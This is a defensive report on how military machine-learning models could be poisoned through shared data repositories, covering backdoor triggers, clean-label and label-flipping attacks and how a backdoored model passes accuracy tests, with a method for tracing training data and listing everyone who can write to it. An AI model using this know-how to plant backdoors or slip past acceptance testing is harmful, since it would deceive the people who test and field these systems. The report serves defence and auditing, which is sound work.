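# Shared defense data repositories as a route for poisoning military machine learning

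## What data poisoning is and why shared data matters

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. Armed forces increasingly use machine learning to pick out vehicles in drone video, classify signals and support targeting, and several programs may train their models on data from the same shared repository. Someone who can alter that data may change every model trained on it, without needing access to the weapons or networks on which the models later run.

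### From labelled pictures to a weapon

To build a model that can tell warships from merchant ships in pictures from a patrol aircraft, for example, developers collect thousands of pictures, pay people to label each one ("frigate", "tanker", "fishing boat"), and run a program that adjusts the model until its answers agree with the labels. They don't write rules about hulls or masts. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It can have anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of them, according to *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

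Chen, Liu and colleagues set out the standard notation in an early paper on the subject, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). A training set consists of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, here a picture, and yᵢ is its label. The model is f_θ, with θ standing for all the parameters. Training, in its usual form, looks for the θ that minimises the average error

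(1/N) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. The labels are the only standard of truth in this expression. Fitting a false label lowers the error exactly as fitting a true one does, and a pattern that an enemy planted counts for as much as the shape of a bow.

Developers then test the model on labelled pictures that they held back from training. Afterwards it becomes one part of a larger system. Lohn traces the path from data collection, storage and training through live inputs, one or more models and perhaps a person to a decision and an action. In the ship example, the aircraft's camera supplies both the recordings that someone later turns into a training set and the live picture that the finished model must classify before an operator or a fire-control system acts. The training data can therefore be collected months before the weapon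 is used and held by a different organisation.

A model's error does not necessarily cause a weapon to fire at the wrong target. As Lohn points out, a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic, and a person may override a strange output. In a military system, this protection is weaker if the second model meant to catch the error was also trained on data from the poisoned repository.

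### Poisoning and crafted inputs

People often confuse poisoning with evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and crafts an input that a finished model gets wrong. Lohn demonstrated evasion on a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building. A common image classifier labeled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After a series of small changes, invisible to most people, it labeled the photograph a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack program exploited ordinary imperfections in the classifier, which nobody had tampered with.

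The reference work for these terms is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues). According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks partly by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. The stage also matters to a defender, because an evasion attacker has to influence what the sensor sees when the model is in use, while a poisoner has to reach the data before training and may need to do nothing more.

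Some publications mistake evasion attacks, which fool a finished model, for poisoning, and this makes poisoning look better documented than it is. A January 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute cited two evasion attacks as proof that poisoning was a real threat. In one, researchers made a turtle-shaped object whose surface pattern led a Google model to classify it as a rifle. In the other, the Chinese company Tencent steered a Tesla towards oncoming traffic by putting a small sticker on the road. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, similarly uses a sticker on a stop sign to illustrate "latent poisoning", although the experiment it cites attacked models that nobody had poisoned.

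### What attackers want and how they get it

Surveys of the field list the same three aims for poisoning attacks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà et al., 2022) defines them by the errors the attacker wants to cause.

Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, raises a model's error rate on ordinary inputs of all kinds. A ship recognizer damaged this way would misidentify ships of every type. Testers have a good chance of noticing the errors, though they may blame poor-quality data rather than an attack.

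In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make errors on a chosen set of ordinary inputs, such as pictures of one class of missile boat, and to work normally on everything else. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), Zhao and colleagues describe a variant that targets a whole subpopulation of the data while preserving accuracy on the rest. A test is more likely to reveal the damage if it includes many pictures of that missile boat.

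A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. To create one, the attacker adds training pictures that contain the trigger and carry a label the attacker has chosen. If the trigger is a painted symbol and the label is "fishing boat", a model with the backdoor classifies ordinary frigates correctly but classifies a frigate with the symbol on its side as a fishing boat. Unlike the other two aims, a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, first on the data and later in the field.

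An attacker can poison a dataset by changing labels or content, either by altering existing records or by inserting new ones. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the simplest case of a changed label, in which a data collector paid by a foreign intelligence agency relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a "passenger jet". This works, but Lohn concedes that it may be too easy to detect, since anyone who opens the file can see the mistake.

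Changing content while leaving labels correct is harder to do and much harder to detect. In a demonstration called "poison frogs", researchers made tiny alterations to pictures of frogs. The labels remained correct, so reviewing them would not have revealed the attack, and a person looking through the pictures would have seen only frogs. The model trained on them nevertheless classified planes as frogs, because the alterations had moved the frog pictures close to planes in the network's internal representation.

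Many backdoors combine a mark on the picture with a false label. Hershkovitz gives hypothetical military examples, such as satellite-image software that classifies any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly, or a drone recognition model trained on images of enemy vehicles labeled "civilian truck".

### How a backdoored model passes its tests

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger, and most acceptance tests report this figure. A backdoor can leave it almost unchanged. The training error above is an average over all records, so when some are poisoned it splits into two sums, one over the honest pictures and one over the pictures with the trigger. A large network can make both sums small at once because no honest picture contains the painted symbol, so the two sets of labels never contradict each other. The rule "fishing boat if the symbol is present,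 otherwise judge by the ship" fits every record.

The tester then measures only the second half of that rule. Suppose a sound model gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary test pictures right. A backdoored model that gets the same 950 right also scores 95 percent, because no test picture contains the symbol. Adding more ordinary pictures would not reveal the backdoor.

Backdoors do not always work well. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried a published attack on a military task. They gathered 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, blended a small square patch into a share of the training images, and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then measured how often a patch in a test image made the detector report a truck, and the detector's F1 score on clean images, which falls when the detector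 misses objects or reports ones that are not there.

The best attack succeeded 52.2 percent of the time. It needed a poisoning rate (the share of poisoned records in the training set) of 40 percent and lowered the F1 score from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop Liezenga and colleagues thought unlikely to go unnoticed. In a test on a newer detector with a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the F1 score stayed at 87.9 or above, compared with 94.9 for the unpoisoned version, but the attack succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. The newer detector also labeled unpatched objects as trucks, often at a similar or higher rate than patched ones. The team infers that so many false labels had taught it to associate other features with trucks as well as, or instead of, the patch.

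Their dataset was small, and a detector has to locate objects as well as name them, so the result does not settle what a capable attacker could do to a large military corpus. The same attack had done better when its inventors tested it on two bigger civilian datasets, with success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 percent at a poisoning rate of 30 percent. A competent backdoor can preserve clean accuracy, but a tester should not assume that every poisoning attempt does. The amount of poison needed varies widely between attacks and tasks.

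### Why armed forces pool their data

Shared repositories come in three kinds. An enterprise data platform collects records from many offices, such as maintenance logs, reports and imagery, and gives programs common tools for finding and extracting them. A sensor-data lake stores more or less raw recordings from cameras, radars, sonars or radio receivers, often before anyone knows which model will use them. A curated training corpus contains selected, labelled images or signals that are ready for training. A poisoned record reaches a model most directly from a corpus, because everything there is meant for training, while a record in a lake must first get through selection and labelling.

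The most obvious reason to share data is to save money. ImageNet, a civilian image collection that much of computer vision was developed on, has more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures in over 20,000 categories. Lohn observes that developers start from it because building an equivalent is slow and expensive. Military labelling probably costs more per picture, because the labeller has to know one armoured vehicle from another and may need a security clearance.

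Military data is also scarce, and the most important targets may appear in few recordings. Liezenga and colleagues assembled a research dataset of 2,438 labelled objects from public sources, while COCO, a standard civilian dataset, has 2.5 million. They write that working without open datasets or pretrained models is very time-consuming for military developers, and sometimes impossible. Pooling every sighting of a rare launcher is sensible, but rarity also makes poisoning easier. If a repository holds twenty pictures of the launcher and ten are false, half of the examples a model learns from are false for that launcher, however many millions of other records the repository holds.

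The third motive for sharing data is reuse. A dataset that one program has paid for costs the next program little, and a common pipeline spares each office from building its own. The US Army has moved in this direction with Project Linchpin. Jennifer Swanson, the Army's software acquisition chief, described it as a "trusted and secure ML ops pipeline for our programs," according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* (2024).

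### "Poison in the Well" and closed stores

Lohn's policy brief for CSET gives the fullest account of the danger in sharing. He starts by noting that developers make little of a machine-learning system themselves. When Google moved its translation service to neural networks, its engineers replaced 500,000 lines of code with 500, most of which linked to existing datasets, trained models and code libraries. Each of these resources has its own contributors, and a developer who uses them can hardly identify everyone involved. A contaminated resource may contaminate everything that draws on it. Attackers of ordinary software have targeted shared sources for years for this reason, as Russian hackers did in the SolarWinds operation, which reached many American companies and government agencies. Lohn expects the same to happen in machine learning, though he admits that nobody knows exactly how serious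 the risk is.

He writes about public resources, and part of his argument applies only to them. Anyone may contribute to an open-source library. Between 2017 and 2020, attackers uploaded malicious packages with names resembling popular ones to the main Python distribution site at least 40 times. In another case, a tired volunteer handed a library with two million weekly downloads to a stranger, who added code to steal Bitcoin. A defense repository behind a classified network, with named account holders, does not offer attackers those particular openings.

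His Juniper example still applies, however. Juniper Networks sold firewalls with closed source code, so the intruders had to break into the company first. They then added a password that looked like programmers' debugging text and changed how the software generated a random number used in encryption. The password stayed there for two years while customers around the world kept installing the product. A closed store is harder to break into, but it may do little to stop poisoned data from spreading afterwards, because users trust what comes out of it. The example of the bribed data collector also applies, because he doesn't need to break in.

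Agencies can also bring public material into a closed store themselves. Hershkovitz argues that an adversary need not breach a classified network to influence a classified model, because defense and intelligence agencies frequently adapt public models for their own use, but he names no program that does so. Liezenga and colleagues report a dependence on open datasets and pretrained models, which is consistent with his claim, but it remains unclear how common the practice is in fielded systems.

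Lohn's proposed remedies include a repository of known-good data, models and libraries, each with a digital fingerprint for checking copies. A defense ministry could inspect one well-guarded repository more easily than a hundred sources, but a single successful alteration there would reach the most programs.

### The public record

None of the works discussed here reports a confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military training set. Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases of data poisoning, but none involves military training data. Two are research demonstrations, one on web-scale datasets and one on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The other two are hostile acts against open systems. In one, users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce racist messages in 2016. In the other, investigators counted more than 1,900 links to the pro-Russian Pravda network across 44 language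 editions of Wikipedia. An undated ExecutiveGov article promoting a defense conference asserts that adversaries are actively trying to compromise defense AI and may be targeting its data, but it names no incident. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a 2023 report on an expert workshop by Musser, Spring and colleagues, describes a similar situation for AI systems in general. Attacks had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting weaknesses in deep-learning systems.

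The closest thing to an official statement came from Swanson, who told a conference in April 2024, "I don't think our data is poisoned now," according to Breaking Defense. In saying this, she cited no inspection of the data. In the same remarks she asked, "How do you know that your data has not been poisoned?" and said that the Army did not fully know how to secure such a pipeline.

Even if attacks had happened, we would not expect to see public reports of them. A backdoor has no visible effect until the model receives the trigger, which might not happen until a future war. Less severe damage can be mistaken for the normal decline in a model's performance as conditions change. A military that discovered an attack would have reasons to classify it, and the attacker would have reasons to hide it. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army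 lawyer, urges the United States to poison adversaries' training data as covert action, and thinks that insertion by human agents would be "nearly impossible to attribute". His article gives no evidence that any state has done this.

The lack of reported attacks could also mean that nobody has tried. Attackers have plenty of easier ways in through ordinary software, and Liezenga and colleagues found that their attack took a kind of trial and error that an outsider presumably could not carry out.

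The absence of publicly known cases is weak evidence against poisoning when poisoning is unlikely to be exposed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst puts the chance that some military training set has been successfully poisoned at 20 percent, and the chance that such an event would have become public at 10 percent. Hearing of no case should lower the first estimate only to about 18 percent (0.2 × 0.9, divided by 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8). If the chance of exposure were 90 percent, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. The lower chance of exposure seems more realistic for a dormant backdoor in a classified system.

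## Finding which repositories feed which weapon programs

To judge whether poisoned data could have reached a weapon, a tester first has to find out which data the weapon's models were trained on. It is best to work backwards from the weapon, because a repository's managers may know who downloaded from it but are less likely to know what the downloaders built.

### Working back from the weapon

The tester begins by identifying the exact model file on the fielded system. One weapon may carry several models, such as a detector that finds objects in a picture and a classifier that names them, and a software update may replace any of them, so the tester has to trace each file separately. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, shows whether the file on the weapon matches the one in the developer's records.

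The next step is to list the snapshots behind that file. A snapshot is a fixed, identifiable version of a dataset, as used in one training run, and a single model often has more than one. Its developers may have started from a base model that another company trained on broad data, then adapted it with military pictures and some computer-generated ones. All of this data belongs on the list because it shaped the model's parameters. The test pictures belong there too, because if they came from the same repository, whoever altered the training data could also have altered the test.

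The tester then traces each snapshot to the store it came from. Contractors often work from copies, and a copy has changed if its hash differs from that of the store's version. The tester also traces the data in the store to its original source. A labelled picture has two sources, since a satellite company may have supplied the picture and a labelling firm the label "frigate", and either the picture or the label could be false.

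The records eventually run out. A training run may have no surviving log, a vendor may refuse to list the data behind its base model, or a log may give only the "latest version" of a dataset that changes every week. The tester should write down where the records end, what is missing and who might still have it, and should not assume that the data came from the likeliest repository. A link is documented if a record connects this data to this model. If the two are merely in the same organisation and it would make sense to use the data for the model, the link is only plausible.

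Shared data can also reach a weapon without being used for machine learning. In one documented case, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, maintains a worldwide model of the Earth's gravity. According to NGA's guide to its capabilities (2025), weapons need this model to limit their aiming errors, and it supports the guidance of ballistic missiles. False gravity values might send a missile off course, but a tester would look for them with quite different methods from those used to find poisoned training data.

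### An invented repository

No official publication cited below gives the share of a repository that any weapon program trains on. Calculations about poisoning need such numbers, so the worked examples use an invented repository of 1,000,000 curated, labelled training images, of which 100,000 show ships. Five invented programs, A to E, each train an image-recognition model on an independently drawn random share of these images.

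| Invented program | Share of the repository | Images drawn | Ship images, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| B | 40% | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| C | 25% | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| D | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| E | 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The five draws add up to 1.4 million images from a store of one million, so many images must train more than one model.

Suppose a tester traces program C's training data. The developer's training log lists a single snapshot of 250,000 images, and its hash matches a version that the repository's managers kept. For 200,000 of the images, the managers can also name the sensor and the labelling team. The other 50,000 arrived in a bulk transfer from an older store that has since closed, and nobody kept its records. The tester records a break covering a fifth of program C's training data. Because C drew its images at random, about a fifth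 of the whole repository probably has the same break, and the other four programs have inherited it.

Tracing a real repository from public sources is much harder. The US government publishes contract values and user counts fairly freely, but seldom anything like a training log.

### Advana and the War Data Platform

Advana, short for "advancing analytics", is the largest shared data store in the Department of Defense. It began as an accounting project, set up by the department's chief financial officer to pull data from business systems that mostly could not exchange it. In 2021, Booz Allen Hamilton won a five-year, $647 million contract to expand the platform, which later moved to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026).

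On January 9, 2026, the deputy secretary split Advana into three programs in a memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). He named the core layer, which collects data and serves it to users, the War Data Platform. Its team was to provide standardised access so that offices across the department could quickly build software agents and other applications. A second team would support the financial audit, and a third would move Advana's remaining applications to the new platform. He wanted the platform to serve warfighting and intelligence missions too, but he told officials to bring in financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data first.

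Accenture Federal Services won the main integration contract on June 25, 2026. It is worth up to $821 million over five years, including four option years.

Published figures for the platform's size measure different things. CDAO's undated page *Analytic Tools* says Advana has data from more than 400 business systems. In August 2026, DefenseScoop reported that the War Data Platform had more than 700 data sources. In October, MeriTalk (2026) reported 800 sources and about 3 million users across all of CDAO's enterprise data work. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) also gives 3 million as the department's total civilian and military personnel. MeriTalk's user figure therefore probably covers everyone who could use the tools, and the number who regularly use the platform may be far smaller.

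The closest thing to an official claim that any of this data trains weapons came in June 2026 from Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer. DefenseScoop paraphrased him as telling a conference that the fused data would be accessible to many applications and weapons systems. He also said that during Operation Epic Fury his office had connected dozens of new feeds in real time as the combatant command asked for them.

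Both remarks concern live data. A weapon that receives a false position from a live feed may strike the wrong place even if its models are sound, but this is not data poisoning in the sense used here. The feeds could plausibly become training data if someone later records them and labels a selection, but Stanley did not describe this.

For now the platform mainly serves analysis. *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, November 2026) reports that officials had identified 70 critical systems that hold most of the department's financial data and set up recurring feeds from them. Databricks software ingests the data, and officials reconcile the transactions in Palantir's Foundry. None of these accounts mentions labelled images, which a target recognizer needs. A model that predicts spare-parts shortages, or an agent that counts munitions,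 is much more likely than a target recognizer to depend on the platform.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told DefenseScoop that without properly tagged data, the Pentagon relies on poorly structured local datasets and on whatever went into its base models. If he is right, a tester who traces a weapon's training data will often find that it came from a contractor's server or a program's own folder and never passed through the big shared platform.

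Testers should also be careful with the platform's audit results. An official release of September 3, 2026, listed by Newsroom America, announced a clean "SOC-1 Type 2" opinion on the platform's controls. This kind of audit covers controls that matter for financial reporting, so it is good evidence that someone checks who can change a ledger entry, but it would not reveal a false label on a picture of a tank.

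### Maven and its labelled images

Maven's links to data repositories are much better documented. Maven began in 2017 as a project to detect and track objects in surveillance footage, but the name now covers two things that a tester has to distinguish. NGA Maven develops computer-vision models that find and identify objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is a Palantir product that combines many kinds of data on one screen and helps staff choose and strike targets.

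In September 2024, when inviting bids for a labelling contract called Sequoia, NGA (2024) said the contract would support Maven, whose algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". Sequoia was NGA's largest labelling effort to date, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that NGA awarded it in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems and the satellite-imagery firm Vantor among its partners.

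The models then produce detections that other systems use. NGA wrote in its 2025 guide that Maven had produced millions of labels and detections, which went to "multiple platforms". In March 2026, NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told a House subcommittee that the program had more than 30,000 active users and incorporated more than 40 tools from the services and combatant commands. Markham (2026) added that NGA was working with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, to fit the tools into commands' work on automatic target recognition, software that picks out targets in sensor data.

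NGA did not name the platforms, but the Smart System is very likely one of them, because NGA was still administering it when the deputy secretary ordered its transfer to CDAO in March 2026. Stanley demonstrated the system that month. He selected an object on the screen, turned it into a detection, moved the detection into a workflow and chose a way to attack it, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was already using the system. NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, had earlier said that Army leaders wanted units to use Maven to choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour, MeriTalk reported.

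At that speed, a missed target may be harder to catch than a false one. If a backdoored model reports a civilian truck as a launcher, an officer may catch the mistake when reviewing the picture, but if the model fails to report a launcher, the officer may have no picture to review. Other sensors could still find the launcher, since the Smart System takes in data from more than 150 sources, a number that Tom's Hardware attributes to Palantir's public demonstrations.

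Labels therefore have a documented route into Maven's models, and the models' detections very probably reach software that people use to select targets. But NGA has not named the store that holds Maven's labelled images, identified the dataset snapshots used to train any model, or said what share of images any two models have in common. NGA said the Sequoia labelling contract would serve multiple programs across the agency and the Department of Defense. This shows that the programs share a labelling workforce, but they may not share labels, because one contract can fill several separate stores.

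It is also unclear whether the same pictures train models that run aboard missiles or drones. This is plausible because reusing them would save money and Markham mentioned target recognition, but he named no weapon. A program's training log could confirm the link.

NGA describes one shared store intended for training. In 2025, its Unclassified Data Lake held 1.4 million images, nearly 200 terabytes, from commercial satellite operators such as Planet, Capella and ICEYE and from other sources. More than 200 people in government, private industry and universities were using it, and NGA says they can build, train and deploy machine-learning models across its holdings. It is the clearest published example of a sensor-data lake that feeds machine learning. It is unknown whether any model trained there has ended up in a weapon. A research team could easily develop a ship detector in the lake and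 hand it to a classified program as a base model. The program's own records might then begin with the finished detector rather than the images used to train it.

NGA is also piloting a scheme to test and certify models, with four levels of accreditation based on the mission and how much the model does by itself. An accredited model's file would be a sensible place to look for the missing snapshots.

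### The Unified Data Library

The Space Force's Unified Data Library is a cloud-based repository of data on objects in orbit and many other subjects. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched it in 2018, mainly to control access to data bought from companies. By early 2024 it held more than 300 types of data, including launch notices, satellite tracks and warnings of close approaches, according to Sodders in *Space Systems Command’s UDL Provides Data Solutions at the Speed of Battle*.

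The library's users are better documented than those of most defense repositories. A report quoted by Breaking Defense (2024) listed more than 2,000 government accounts, 1,700 commercial, 150 academic and 125 allied, in 25 countries. Roughly half of the account holders were outside the US government. The library supported 12 programs of record (programs with formal status and more stable funding), and up to 70 applications drew more than 200 million records from it every day.

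Some of those applications are close to combat. The contractor Kratos says in *Is the Tide Turning for Commercial Space Domain Awareness?* that the space-tracking system ATLAS draws on the library through another data platform, Warp Core. Sodders describes a 45-pound version of the library that crews can connect to an aircraft, where it stores data on speed, location, fuel and armament. But DefenseScoop (2025) noted that users have criticised the library's inability to interface with operational systems.

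All of these are operational uses. On training, Sodders reports only that the Space Force was working on applying machine learning to the library's data. A model that predicts satellite manoeuvres would be an obvious product, and its training data would be tracks, which nobody can check by looking at a picture. No source discussed here identifies a weapon model trained on the library's data. For now, a tester should list the library as a repository that supplies data for operations and might one day supply it for training.

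The library also shows how routine administrative changes can make data harder to trace. Bluestaq, the company that runs it, also runs an online marketplace where vendors sell data that reaches users through the library. The Government Accountability Office's *National Security Space* (2026) counted 319 vendors in the marketplace in July 2026. It also reports that when the office asked for the marketplace's purchase records, Bluestaq said it could not easily supply those from before January 2023, because it had archived them after upgrading its accounting system. A tester tracing a model trained on 2022 data would have the same problem.

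GAO also found that Bluestaq's government contract, with a ceiling of $649 million, had expired on July 31, 2026 while officials were still working on a successor. The department generally licenses the data in the marketplace rather than buying it, and some officials worried about keeping long-term access. A program that loses its license might be unable to retrieve the original records again to compare with its training copy.

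### The services and the allies

In a strategy cleared for publication in April 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) told the owners of AI projects to use enterprise datasets "wherever possible to minimize redundancy and optimize resources." It also promised common pipelines for building and testing models, as well as pretrained models. Air Force programs are therefore likely to share training data, though the strategy is only a plan and does not identify any dataset or weapon. When two recognizers learn from the same dataset, the second is a weaker check on the first.

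Someone testing an Army target recognizer would first ask the managers of Project Linchpin, the Army's common pipeline, for training logs. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* reports that Lt. Gen. Michelle Schmidt, the Army's intelligence chief, has called automated target recognition a key aid to faster targeting from brigade level upwards, but the article doesn't name any data store behind it. An Army unit's use of Maven also doesn't show that the Army's own recognizers were trained on Maven's images.

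In his January memorandum, the deputy secretary praised the Navy's leading role in supporting the audit and Advana. This documents a financial link between the Navy and the platform, but gives no information about the images used to train a ship classifier on a patrol aircraft. A tester would have to start the search with the program office's own records.

Sharing data with allies adds repositories that no American office controls. The Space Force has been developing the Allied eXchange Environment, a connection for passing secret data between nations' computers within seconds or minutes. Sodders quotes its manager, Lt. Col. Dan Kimmich, describing it as a landing point for allied data that would synchronise with the US database. If it works as he describes, a record from an ally's sensor could end up in an American training snapshot, and only the ally could trace it all the way back to its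 source.

NATO has been moving the same way. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *NATO aims to spur space industry, help militaries by joining data marketplace*, reported in November that the alliance aimed to join a marketplace to make information easier to sell and share. As with the Unified Data Library, there is no documentation of whether bought data is used to train target recognizers. For smaller allies, tracing a weapon program's training data may well lead to public data, given the dependence on it that the TNO researchers reported.

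### The January 2026 data-access orders

On the day his deputy restructured Advana, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to open its data. He directed CDAO to enforce the department's "DoD Data Decrees". Every military department and component had to keep a catalog of its data, system interfaces and means of access, at all levels of classification, and deliver the current version to CDAO within 30 days, by February 8. The catalogs had been mandatory since May 2021, but some offices had presumably neglected them.

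He also authorised CDAO to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines". An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. MeriTalk reported that in October Andrew Mapes, the principal deputy at CDAO (which became the Super Intelligence Office in November), described the resulting expectation as "you are going to share your data".

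This mostly helps anyone tracing a weapon's training data. The catalogs should reveal data stores that testers didn't know about, and offices will find it harder to refuse a request that comes through CDAO. But a catalog of existing data won't show which model was trained on which version.

On paper, wider read access does not increase the number of people who can change the data. The Department of War orders access and release, but gives nobody permission to alter another office's records. If a store enforces read-only accounts, new readers cannot change the originals. They may even help, because some of them may notice a false label.

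A program with read-only access can still change a repository if the repository's managers accept data from it. Suppose that program E in the invented repository has read-only access. Its engineers download their 50,000 images, correct 2,000 labels and send the corrections to the managers, who accept them. Program E has now changed what programs A to D will train on next time. If the managers decline, the engineers might post their corrected copy on their own server, and program D might train on that. The repository would be unchanged, but D's model would depend on a data store that may not be listed in any catalog.

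For poisoning, new connections to a repository matter more than new readers. When Stanley's office adds dozens of feeds to the War Data Platform, the supplier of each feed can put records into it. Hegseth also told programs that buy AI to expose their interfaces, with enough documentation for outside companies to connect without the main contractor's help. Some of those connections will presumably carry data in both directions.

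Read access also helps an attacker who can already write to a repository. Someone who can browse the invented repository can count the pictures of a rare ship, see how the labellers describe it and make false records that resemble the real ones. That knowledge helps with subtler attacks too, such as the one with the altered frog pictures.

Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could directly affect write controls, because it can waive requirements that are not in statute. He listed data sharing, authorisations to operate, and test and evaluation among the areas where he wanted blockers removed. A rule that two people must approve every change to a label would normally be policy rather than statute, so the board could probably waive it if a program complained that it was too slow. Nothing published so far shows that the board has waived such a rule. A program office can find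 out by asking the managers of each data store for a list of their waivers.

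## Listing everyone and everything that can write to the repository

A repository's managers can usually print a list of the accounts with permission to change its data, but the list will omit some of the people and programs that could poison the data. In the invented repository, the list would omit program E's account, which is read-only, even though the managers accepted the program's corrected labels. A writer is any person, account, program, sensor or outside party whose actions can change what the repository holds, so program E is a writer.

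### Building the table

For each writer, the tester records who or what it is, which data it can change, by what route, what check its changes must pass and what log they leave. The entry for data needs to be specific, because a record has several parts. One writer may be able to change a picture but not its label, while another can change the recorded time and place, or move pictures from the training set to the test set. Deletion also counts as a change, because a model will hardly learn to recognise a rare launcher if someone removes nineteen of its twenty pictures, even though they have inserted nothing false.

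The tester can start from the data by picking perhaps fifty records of different ages and origins. For each part of each record, the tester asks who or what set it, who changed it last and who else could have set or changed it. This reveals scripts, suppliers and former contractors that the account list leaves out.

The tester can check the table for gaps using *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It divides an AI system into its environment (networks, computers and storage), its software platform, the model and the data. An administrator writes to a repository through the environment, a cleaning script through the platform, a labelling model through the model and an annotator through the data. If one of the four has no writers in the table, the tester has probably missed some. *SAFE-AI*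 also warns that assessors used to ordinary IT systems may overlook threats specific to AI. They might miss an annotator who poisons the data by changing labels, for instance, because the system is designed to let annotators change them.

The tester then separates nominal permission from effective power. Nominal permission is what the rules allow a writer to change. Effective power is the largest change the writer can get into a training snapshot without anyone else's agreement. To find it, the tester can draw an arrow from X to Y wherever X can change Y and no independent check would stop the change. A writer's effective power covers everything the tester can reach by following arrows from that writer. If an engineer can edit a script, and the script runs under an account that can overwrite labels, the engineer can overwrite labels, even if no permission list grants that access. A check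 removes an arrow only if it would catch the change in question, and a program that rejects damaged image files would not catch false labels.

The list doesn't need separate rows for intruders, because an intruder who steals a password can do whatever its owner can do. The DoW Inspector General (2026) warned that failing to scan networks regularly and fix weaknesses promptly could let adversaries move through the department's network and reach sensitive mission data.

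The documented access failures below involve labelling firms, a battlefield platform and cloud maintenance. None is a known case of poisoning. No comparable failures are documented for uploading units, allied feeds, model-generated labels or staged scenes, so most of what follows about them is inferred from how such repositories work.

### Sensor operators and uploading units

Crews and units record most military images and decide which to upload. Their equipment attaches the time, place and camera settings. A dishonest member could alter an image before uploading it, and the repository would have no original to compare it with. The member could also withhold every recording of one class of ship, which would leave no false record to find.

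The crew may not be the only people who can write data at this stage. A contractor who updates the camera's software can affect every picture it takes afterwards, and so can someone who services the unit's upload laptop. Shared accounts make it harder to tell these people apart. If thirty members of a squadron use one upload account, investigators can trace an upload to the squadron from the log, but not to a person.

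Flight records offer some protection, because a picture labeled as coming from a patrol should match the aircraft's route that day. They would not reveal a small alteration to a genuine picture.

### Annotators and the firms that employ them

Annotators have the most direct control over labels, and customers may know little about these workers. In 2018, an account executive at Figure Eight, which distributed labelling work to people online, confirmed the firm's role in Project Maven. He told The Intercept (2019) that the workers did not know they were working for the military or for Google, then a Maven contractor.

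This arrangement gives some protection, because a foreign intelligence service would have trouble working out which workers to bribe. But a worker may guess the purpose from the pictures, and a program that buys labels through such a firm may know little about the workers. The case shows only that people outside the military labelled data for Maven without knowing who their customer was, not that any of them falsified a label.

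Labelling firms now advertise stricter arrangements. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* offers to turn video, radar and other sensor data into training sets using "cleared human labelers". The company is a large defense supplier. Gokmen (2026), in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*, reports that its Pentagon agreement grew from $100 million in September 2025 to $500 million, though he describes the work as data analysis and decision support rather than labelling.

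*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had left confidential AI training materials for these three commercial clients in Google documents that anyone could open, and that outsiders could edit some of them. Business Insider had found the problem after reviewing dozens of the files. The clients named were not military, and being able to edit a project document is not the same as being able to edit a label.

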